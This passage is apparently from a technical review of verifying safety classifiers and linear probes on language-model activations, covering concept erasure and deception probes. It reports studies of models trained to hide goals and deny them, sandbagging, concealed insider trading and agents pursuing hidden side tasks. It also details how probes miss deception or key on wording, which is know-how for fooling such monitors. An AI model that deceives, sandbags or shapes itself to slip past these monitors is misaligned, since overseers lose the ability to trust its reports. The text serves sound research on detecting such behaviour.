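The team also checked how well the boxes fit the concept by building them from 9,900 of the harmful prompts and testing them on the other 100 and on 100 benign prompts. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new harmful prompts, but its precision was only 56%, so at least 44 of the 100 benign prompts were in it too. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have violated the specification for GPT-2, because it would have classified those prompts as benign.

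Llama's single box had a precision of 89% but contained only 23% of the new harmful prompts. Using several boxes raised this to at most 28%, while precision fell to about 64%. Much of the drop in coverage would occur simply because Llama's activations have more entries, although Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama spreads its representations of harm over a vast area. A new prompt is inside a box only if it stays within the recorded range in every direction. In any one direction, the chance that it falls outside the range of 9,900 similar prompts is 2 in 9,901. If the directions were independent, a box with 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, would contain about 86% of new prompts, and one with Llama's 4,096 would contain about 44%. Fitting the rotation to the same prompts probably lowers the second figure further.

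### Coverage under a fitted distribution

The region in the last row of the table, unlike the others, has no hard boundary. The team fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the harmful activations. For activations drawn from one of these distributions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, z follows a bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. A standard formula gives the share of that curve above the threshold, and the coverage is the weighted average of these shares.

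The result, which Kezins and colleagues call a probabilistic certificate, describes the fitted distribution, not real prompts. At its optimal threshold, BERT flagged 86% of the harmful test prompts, while its fitted coverage is 55%. Llama flagged all of them, while its fitted coverage is 80%. BERT's mixture has only one component, so its curve has essentially the mean and variance of z over the 10,000 prompts. Counting how many of those prompts BERT flags would give the true share without assuming a bell curve. The 100% for BERT must be rounded, since at least one of the prompts scored 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13.

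Llama's activations have too many dimensions for the team to fit a full covariance matrix to several components. They used one that ignores how different entries vary together, so the spread of z, and therefore the 80%, could be too high or too low. This kind of mixture described where harmful prompts lie much better than the boxes did. Its high-probability region contained up to 97% of new harmful prompts for Llama.

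### Violations without a prompt and prompts outside the region

The corner that the formula returns, like almost every other point in the box, is not the activation of any prompt. Mishra and colleagues warn that unsafe behaviour caused by editing activations doesn't show that a prompt could cause it. Similarly, a violation at the corner matters in deployment only if some harmful prompt produces an activation close enough to it.

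For GPT-2 and Llama, the main reason a corner cannot be turned back into text is probably that no prompt produces it. Kezins and colleagues instead say the reason is that the activation compresses the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that an exhaustive search could in principle recover a real prompt from its activation. It would be more useful to search for harmful prompts whose activations lie near the corner and check their scores.

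A pass would guarantee that the classifier flags any prompt whose activation lies in the region, including prompts that nobody has written yet. It would guarantee nothing about harmful prompts whose activations lie outside the region. The paper lists weapons, privacy violations and self-harm as topics that the 10,000 prompts don't cover. Even for toxic statements from the same dataset, a pass for Llama's single box would have left out about 77% of new ones. Attackers also have good reason to look for wordings that the developers didn't collect, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the activations for those wordings lie in the region.

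Another option is to learn the boundary from both safe and unsafe examples. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) learns a set of linear inequalities on a model's activations and treats an activation as safe if it meets all of them. Different inequalities came to detect different kinds of harm. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the best shape. These regions don't fit easily into the guardrail proof because the unsafe side is unbounded, and a linear score almost always falls below any threshold somewhere on it. A verifier would again need a bounded region drawn from data.

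### Regions around sentences

The rotated boxes come from *NLP Verification* (2024), in which Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues enclose variants of one sentence at a time. They use a fixed encoder, which turns a whole sentence into a vector, followed by a small classifier. One dataset contains ways of asking "are you a robot?", which some laws may require a chatbot to answer truthfully, and the other contains medical questions. The classifier has a hidden layer, so the closed formula doesn't apply and they need a general verifier.

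Their main concern is what they call the embedding gap, the mismatch between a set of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. They compared small cubes of a fixed size with boxes drawn around a sentence and its altered versions, such as copies with typos, missing words or new phrasing. For each kind of region, they measured how many regions a verifier could prove and how many altered sentences lay in any of them:

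| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Regions proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cube, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | cube, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | box around word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | cube, ±0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | cube, ±0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions | box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

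The smallest cubes are easy to prove but contain almost no other sentences. Casadio's earlier paper *ANTONIO*, which introduced the boxes, calls such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". On the medical questions, the boxes contain about as many sentences as the larger cubes. The verifier proved ten times as many boxes as larger cubes, even though the boxes have a larger average volume, so shape matters here too, as well as size. However, the last column counts sentences in all regions, including regions the verifier couldn't prove.

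Training the classifier on the worst points in these boxes and using a stronger verifier, α,β-CROWN, raised the proved share of medical boxes to 88.41%. A weaker verifier that can also handle zonotopes, which are box-like shapes with slanted sides, proved 29.10% of the boxes and 55.73% of the zonotopes.

In a later experiment, the proved medical boxes contained 70.6% of the altered sentences. The boxes appear to have been built around those same sentences, which would explain why this figure is so close to the share of boxes proved, 73.47%. If so, the 70.6% doesn't measure how well the boxes cover new wording.

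A proved box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues looked for altered versions of sentences from the other class and found them in at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions and in none of the medical boxes. One was "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?". The classifier provably treats "You a chump" as a question about being a robot. These counts are low, but they cover only sentences the team generated. The boxes may also be built from examples whose labels are wrong. When a language model rephrased robot questions, two human judges found that the original label still fitted only 78% and 70% of the results.

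How much such errors matter depends on which class the region represents. A harmless sentence inside a region for dangerous questions is needlessly refused, while a dangerous sentence inside a region for safe questions gets through, with a proof that the classifier will call it safe.

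## Whether a bounded linear probe shows that a concept is absent

A developer may want to prove that a region R contains nothing harmful or deceptive, rather than that a guardrail flags a harmful region. This property has the form "concept never present": for every h in R, p(h) < τ. If p is a linear probe and R is a box, the corner formula used for the guardrail gives the probe's highest score exactly, so the proof takes little compute even for a very large model. It is less clear what the proof shows about the concept.

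A probe can score low on every input in R and still distinguish inputs that have the concept from those that don't. Suppose it scores 0.4 on every input in R that has the concept and 0.1 on every other input, and the threshold is 0.5. The specification holds, yet the same probe with a threshold of 0.25 would detect the concept every time. The proof therefore doesn't establish that this probe's scores carry no information about the concept, let alone that no linear probe, or no predictor of any kind, can detect it.

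### What equal averages rule out

Concept erasure is the strongest test case for the two larger claims. It edits activations so that predictors can no longer read a chosen concept from them, for example to keep a classifier from using gender. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) goes far beyond a bound on one probe by proving that no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

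Let μ1 be the average activation of inputs with the concept and μ0 the average for the rest. A linear predictor gives an input with activation h the score a·h + b, and a loss function penalizes scores that don't fit the label. Because the loss is convex, the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses. So the average loss is at least the loss at a·μ1 + b among inputs with the concept, and at least the loss at a·μ0 + b among the others. If μ1 = μ0, the two scores are equal, and a predictor that returns this score for every input does at least as well as the linear predictor.

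Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small positive multiple of (μ1 − μ0)·h to the best constant makes inputs with the concept score higher on average than the others. For a smooth loss such as logistic loss, this lowers the average loss if the multiple is small enough.

LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the one direction in which the averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. This removes one dimension from a 768-dimensional BERT activation.

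A concept can be present in a network's activations even when a verifier proves that a linear probe for it never fires. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the concept is present when the two entries have the same sign. The average activation is (0, 0) both with and without the concept, so the best logistic probe gives every input a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, a verifier can prove that this probe never fires anywhere in the plane. Yet half of the inputs have the concept, and the product of the two entries identifies them without error.

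The theorem is also weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. On the four points, the rule "x1 + x2 is greater than 1" flags only (1, 1), so it is right about three of the four. Rare extreme values can make such a rule even more accurate. Suppose an activation has a single entry h. When the concept is present, h is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest. When it is absent, h is −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but the rule "h is positive" is right 99% of the time. Equal averages do rule out perfect linear separation, because perfect separation would make the average scores differ.

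### What later layers can recover

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examined whether running a classifier on activations can recover a concept that has been erased from them. A log-linear model is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, or by a softmax if there are several classes. They call activations log-linearly guarded if the best such model's average log loss in predicting the concept is less than ε below that of the best guess that ignores the activations.

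If the later classifier has only two labels, its output can't reveal more than the guarded activations do. The proof covers models that output one of two fixed probabilities. A second model that receives only the classifier's label can draw only boundaries that a single linear model could have drawn on the activation itself.

The argument fails with more labels. For example, four classes can have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number. The softmax then picks the quadrant that contains the activation, and the quadrant determines whether the two entries have the same sign.

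Ravfogel and colleagues then tested this on BERT activations of short biographies, after using an earlier linear method to remove gender from the activations. Linear probes did at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. Softmax classifiers with four to eight outputs, trained to leak gender, recovered it perfectly. The result shows only that a later layer can recover gender, since ordinary classifiers that choose between two professions leaked far less.

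A ReLU layer can recover the concept too. On the four points, max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2) is 2 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The head of a network can therefore use a concept that the best linear probe misses entirely, and a proof that the probe never fires would not reveal this.

### Probes that depend on a correlated feature

Even when activations contain the concept in a simple linear form, training may produce a probe that partly detects something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin probes, which keep the nearest training points as far from the decision boundary as possible. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough. The proof assumes a setting that favours the probe, since the concept has its own entries in the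 activation and these alone allow 100% accuracy. But if another feature also separates the training points closest to the boundary, the probe gives it some weight too, because this widens the margin.

In a small example, an activation vector has two entries, c for the concept and m for a correlated feature. The training points with the concept are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only c classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. The probe c + m also classifies them correctly, but the nearest points are about 1.41 from its boundary, so max-margin training chooses it.

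In a region where c lies between −3 and 3 and m between −5 and −4, the score c + m is never above −1. A verifier can therefore prove that the probe never fires there, even though the region includes points with c = 3, which is as clear a case of the concept as any in training. If c stood for harmful intent and m for rude wording, the region would contain both harmful and harmless requests, and the proof would succeed because they are all politely worded.

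### Recovery by nonlinear probes

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how much of a concept a nonlinear probe can still recover after LEACE. They compared LEACE with their own method, LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, the same with and without the concept. The table gives the nonlinear probe's accuracy. The LEOPARD results are for the version that applies LEACE first.

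| Activations and concept | Guessing | No erasure | After LEACE | After LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, gender | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 51.8% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 55.9% |
| Tweets, race as indicated by dialect | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 57.2% |

After an erasure that provably prevents every linear predictor from recovering gender on the data used to fit the erasure, a small neural network still identifies gender in 98.6% of biographies. Another erasure method, LEOPARD, brings that accuracy close to guessing but removes much more of the representation. It keeps 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the person's profession falls from 80.0% to 65.5%.

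In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this drawback. They trained an encoder to produce an erased vector and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that vector plus the concept label. A penalty discouraged dependence between the erased vector and the concept. On BERT biographies, a probe's accuracy for gender fell to about 56%, while about 74% of profession predictions remained correct. For the small Llama model they tested, gender accuracy was still around 63% at the reported setting.

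Accuracy near the guessing rate shows only that the tested probes failed. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, probe accuracy after FaRM, an earlier nonlinear erasure method, was also within about five percentage points of guessing on all three datasets. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after FaRM. They also explain that applying linear erasure in a richer feature space, as kernel methods do, stops only predictors that are linear in that space.

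Linear erasure can even make a concept easier to read. EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, warns of this for a variant that uses each input's true label when editing its activation. Suppose an activation entry is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.6 with the concept and 0.4 without it. The best guess of the label from this entry is right only 60% of the time. Subtracting each group's own average makes both averages zero, but it also changes the possible values to −0.6 and 0.4 with the concept, and −0.4 and 0.6 without it, so every value identifies the label.

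### Unreadable does not mean absent

The strongest of the three claims, that no predictor can read the concept, holds exactly when the activation and the concept are statistically independent. Akbari and colleagues aim for this condition using a dependence measure that is zero only under independence. Simai and colleagues prove that independence together with perfect reconstruction removes the concept and keeps everything else. Their theorem assumes that the activation's other information is already independent of the concept. It also describes the ideal solution over the whole population, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

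If a method did achieve perfect erasure, the concept would be exactly as common in every region of activations as it is overall. If 5% of all requests are harmful and the activations contain no trace of harm, then 5% of the requests in R are harmful too, wherever R is. The specification is meant to establish that harmful requests do not fall in R, which is nearly the opposite of what perfect erasure produces.

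This matters most for properties of the input. A property of the model's own processing, such as deception, must leave some trace in the network if it affects the output. But the trace may be in a layer the probe doesn't read, or in a form a linear probe can't detect.

### Averages over data and bounds over regions

LEACE's guarantee covers all linear predictors, but only on average over the data used to fit it, whereas a verifier's bound holds for a single probe at every point of a region. The bound cannot be extended to all linear probes, because for any two different activations, some linear probe is active on one and not on the other. The claim that no linear probe can detect a concept therefore makes sense only for a distribution of labelled inputs.

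He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on data outside the fitting set. They used photographs of faces, four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, and erased one attribute of each pair. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and nonlinear probes averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

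Equal averages over all the data also don't guarantee equal averages within R, because a concept that doesn't show up in the population average can still be easy to read in part of the population. Of the four points above, two have x1 = 1. For those two, the concept is present exactly when x2 = 1, so a linear probe reads it perfectly.

He et al. found this effect in chest X-rays. They erased the presence of a chest tube from embeddings that were supposed to remain useful for diagnosing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Patients with a pneumothorax are much more likely to have a tube. They prove that if two such properties are associated and the erased activations still contain a linear signal for the diagnosis, the average activations with and without a tube must differ within at least one diagnosis group. After LEACE, a classifier that also received the diagnosis could still detect tubes among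 patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A purely linear classifier reached 0.606, so part of the remaining signal is nonlinear.

Another erasure method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes, made tubes easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Within diagnosis groups, the classifier's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with unedited embeddings.

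### When a probe provably never fires

Suppose a verifier has proved that the probe's score p(h) is below the detection threshold τ for every activation h in a region R. Then either no input with the concept has an activation in R, or some do and the probe misses all of them, however well it detects the concept elsewhere. The proof can't distinguish these two cases.

A good detection rate on ordinary test data shows that the concept is rare in R only if R contains a large enough share of all inputs. Say 1% of all inputs have the concept and the probe misses 5% of those, or 0.05% of all inputs. Every input in R that has the concept is one of these misses. If R contains 60% of all inputs, at most 0.05/60 of them, or about 0.08%, have the concept. But if R contains only 0.05% of all inputs, every one of them could have it. The calculation also assumes that the inputs in use resemble the test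 data. A probe's measured accuracy, including the published accuracy of deception probes, is therefore least useful for proofs about rare or unfamiliar situations.

Reporting the highest score M in the region R, rather than only a pass, can tighten the bound. Every input in R that has the concept scores at most M. If M is far below τ, there may be very few known positives anywhere that score that low, which makes the bound smaller. This doesn't help with the four points, because the best logistic probe gives them all the same score.

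### Known positives and additional probes

One way to test whether a concept is absent from R is to look there for the activations of known positives, which are inputs that people have confirmed to have the concept. A single one in R refutes the claim of absence, because the probe doesn't fire there and so has missed it. Finding none is evidence of absence. For example, if 300 representative positives all fall outside R, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of positives fall inside it. But this evidence comes from the positives and would be the same without the probe or the proof.

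Known positives also can't show that the probe works in R, because the probe would have to fire on a positive in R, and the proof rules that out. Evidence that the probe can detect the concept therefore has to come from outside R. Positives just outside R are the most relevant, but using them still requires assuming that the probe works the same way inside R.

Using several probes looks more promising if their misses are independent. Three such probes that each miss 5% of positives would all miss the same positive only 0.0125% of the time. But linear probes trained on the same activations are unlikely to be independent. On the four points, any number of logistic probes would converge to the same constant. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that probes trained on the same data will also tend to pick up the same correlated feature. To reduce shared errors, a developer would need to use different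 kinds of probe, different layers, and different training data in which polite requests are sometimes harmful.

A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that a linear probe misses. On the square around the four points, the two-ReLU formula reaches 2 at (1, 1), so a verifier returns that point as a counterexample, although the linear probe had passed. Verifying the nonlinear probe takes more computation, but verifiers can easily handle small ReLU networks. If the nonlinear probe also passes, the concept could still be present in a form that it misses, though fewer such forms remain.

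### Causal tests

Causal tests change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE inside language models to erase a concept, which they call concept scrubbing. If the model's behaviour then changes, the model presumably used the concept. If nothing changes, one might conclude that the concept was absent or at least unused.

Both inferences can fail. Kumar and colleagues studied an older test that erases a concept by repeatedly training probes and removing the directions they use. Such probes also use correlated features, so the erasure damages information that the model needs for its main task. Even when a classifier didn't use the concept, the procedure either made it start using the concept or lowered its accuracy. Someone running the test would then wrongly conclude from the lower accuracy that the classifier had used the concept.

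LEACE doesn't rely on a trained probe, but concepts associated with the erased one cause a similar problem. In the X-rays, erasing the chest tube lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues also built a version of LEACE that removes only the linear signal about the tube within each diagnosis group, and with this version the AUROC fell only to 0.865. Most of the first drop therefore came from removing the association between tubes and the diagnosis.

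The same X-rays show why an unchanged output is weak evidence that a concept is absent. After LEACE, the performance of a nonlinear pneumothorax classifier fell by only 0.021, compared with 0.176 for the linear one, so it could still use most of the information that LEACE had hidden from linear classifiers. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use such information too. Even a reliable causal test would only establish whether the model uses a concept, since a request can be harmful without its harmfulness affecting the model's output.

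A more direct experiment would add the concept to activations in R that lack it and check whether the results are still in R. Simai and colleagues' decoder could be used for this because it can rebuild an activation with a different concept label. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using it to shift activations from toxic to non-toxic reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text stayed nearly as close to the topic of the prompt. If many of the edited activations stay in R, the probe is probably missing the concept there. Because these activations are edited, the experimenter would still have to find real inputs with the concept that land in R. If the edited activations always leave R, that supports absence only if the decoder represents the concept accurately.

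## Probes for deception in language models

Deception is a natural candidate for a "concept never present" specification. The value of a proof that a deception probe never fires depends on how often the probe misses deception and on what its trainers counted as deception.

### A probe trained on two instructions

Most later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then train a linear classifier to identify the instruction from the activations. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement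 is true, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. For example, it uses the activations at "The blue whale is the", before the reply gets to "largest" or "smallest". *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) mentions role-playing scenarios as a further source of training data.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic scenarios, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 in these two scenarios. On a role-play dataset, the probe reportedly detected 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

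Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the 96% rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the threshold, the same probe's rate fell to 73.2%. The threshold τ is part of the specification, so correcting it would also change what a verifier has to prove.

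The probe sometimes flags honest replies and often flags fiction. In one test, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The probe flags the model's truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. For a "concept never present" specification, though, misses matter more than false alarms.

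### New scenarios and models trained to lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt includes an instruction to lie. On questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies. The average across the ten datasets was 0.689. Choosing the best of 16 more specific instruction pairs for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721.

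Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest. The probe tended to do better on more capable models.

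The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it when asked. One version believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the old threshold no longer separated them. Balanced accuracy is the relevant measure here because a specification fixes the threshold τ in advance. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the drop, because the probe also performed at chance when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender.

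Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read their written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 varied transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model trained to do badly at mathematics.

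These figures look much better than the earlier ones, but they measure ranking, not performance at a threshold fixed in advance. Asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as using a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" to that question. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for their largest probe.

Detectors still miss many lies at strict thresholds. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, set the threshold separately for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers. At these thresholds, none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models. A probe's accuracy can also change once someone optimises a model against it.

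### Agent trajectories

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. They told some agents to pursue a hidden side task and gave others only the main task. After every step, they appended the question of whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and took the difference between the two scores. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of environments and 98.0% in another, slightly ahead of the best language models that read the agents' actions (97.7% and 97.6%). The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task had begun. The researchers set the thresholds for that false-alarm rate on the same episodes they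 tested, so detection rates on new episodes could be lower.

The probes that did best here are also the hardest to verify. On Kimi K3, the largest model tested, an average of linear probes from six layers reached an AUROC of 0.89, and two probes that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98. One of these two is a small transformer with about eight million parameters. For the linear probes, a verifier could use the corner formula on each layer and on each of the two runs. But this method would treat the activations as independent, although they come from the same transcript, so the bound would be sound but probably loose.

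Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained a linear probe to label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. They report macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes. On six benchmarks, a probe on the small model Qwen3-4B scored 80.7, while the best openly available guard model scored 62.3. When they tested the probe on each benchmark after leaving that benchmark out of training, its average fell to 62.6, barely above the guard's 61.1. On one benchmark, the score fell from 77.5 to 41.7. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from training on similar trajectories.

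They also found that the directions in activation space for two kinds of harm, harmful content and unsafe tool use, are nearly perpendicular. A single linear probe can add the two scores, but a low score for one harm can then offset a high score for the other. Suppose content contributes c, tool use contributes t, and a trajectory passes if c + t is below 1. A trajectory with clearly unsafe tool use, t = 1.5, still passes if c is −1. Bounding c and t separately would avoid this.

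### What the labels measure

In the original training data, the label records which instruction the model received. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probe therefore learns the intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. This result fits their view, but it would also fit a probe that detects a role or a style of prompt. The probe is trained to tell two prompts apart, so it's not surprising that the choice of prompts matters most.

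*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B is instructed to tell with lies it tells uninstructed when a scenario gives it a reason to. Instructed replies were labeled according to the instruction, while a language model labeled the spontaneous ones by checking each reply against facts stated in the prompt. A probe trained on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.980 on instructed ones.

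The probe transferred much worse when it also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly labeled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. A proof that this probe never outputs "fabrication" would therefore give almost no assurance that the model doesn't fabricate spontaneously.

Hollinsworth and colleagues label "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and deliberately leave out intent. In most of their training data, the transcript contradicts the statement, so the researchers don't have to find out separately what the model believes. In the agent tests, however, the label records only whether the side task has begun.

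| Source of the label | A positive label means | Deception or harm that a perfect probe for this label would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: the instruction | The prompt asked for deception | Lies without such an instruction |
| Luikham: a judge that knows the facts | The reply fabricates or omits facts | Deception about facts the judge doesn't have |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: the model's belief | The model states something it believes is false | Misleading replies that are literally true |
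| Jiao and Anderson: safety of the trajectory | At least one step is unsafe | Lies that involve no unsafe step |

A bound on a probe's score can therefore support, at most, a claim about what was labelled. None of these labels records intent directly, so proving that the model "never intends to deceive" would also require an argument linking intent to instructions, beliefs or actions.

It is also hard to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on a model that promotes a fictional company to business customers and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt said that the customer was on the free tier, the model made the same denials, but the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal of promoting the company in that setting, where training had kept it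 close to the original model. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the model was lying and the probe missed it.

Benchmark labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on a widely used set of lies about hazardous knowledge, and its results conflicted with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies.

### Control tasks

A high score on test data doesn't show whether a probe reads the concept from the model's activations or learns the task by itself. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, describe three control tasks, which they apply to probes for concepts such as ambition and envy:

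- They train the probe on activations from random input tokens and test it on real ones. If accuracy drops sharply, the probe depends on information in the activations.
- They shuffle the training labels and test on the correct ones. A sharp drop suggests that the probe needs a real relation between activations and labels.
- They compress the activations to fewer dimensions, which leaves the probe fewer parameters to learn with. Good accuracy with a small probe suggests that the model has already done most of the work.

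The first two checks are easy to pass, because a probe that learned from random data should do badly on real test data no matter how much it can memorize. The third is more informative. The probes still did well with fewer than 80 parameters, even though one model's activations have 4,096 entries.

All three checks can miss the main risk for deception probes, which is that a probe detects wording instead of deception. Activations encode the wording of the prompt and the reply, and even a tiny probe can pick it up. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template used to elicit the lies.

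Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording. In one of their datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these replies, directions built from role-played deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen.

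A different direction worked better. The researchers built it by comparing questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, following every question with the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But it detects whether the model knows the answer, which distinguishes a lie from an honest reply only if the reply is a denial, because a model that knows the answer and gives it is being honest.

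Jiao and Anderson used matched pairs of trajectories that have identical messages and actions and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. The guard models' verdicts on these pairs were no better than chance, but a direction in the models' activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the ranking was close to chance, which is good evidence that the direction doesn't merely detect the edit.

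### Parts that drive the score and parts that drive the output

A probe can pass all these controls and still detect something that the model doesn't use when it writes its reply. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models. They replaced parts of each layer with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates a layer's computation with a few active features. They traced which features contribute to the probe's score and which contribute to the next token, then removed those that contribute only to the score, only to the token, or to both. Each cell of the table gives the probe's score after removal, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

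| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; 0% | 0.43; 100% | 0.67; 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; 0% | 0.09; 100% | 0.08; 17% |

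For toxicity, removing the probe-only features collapsed the score without changing any next tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely moved the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output are separable computations.

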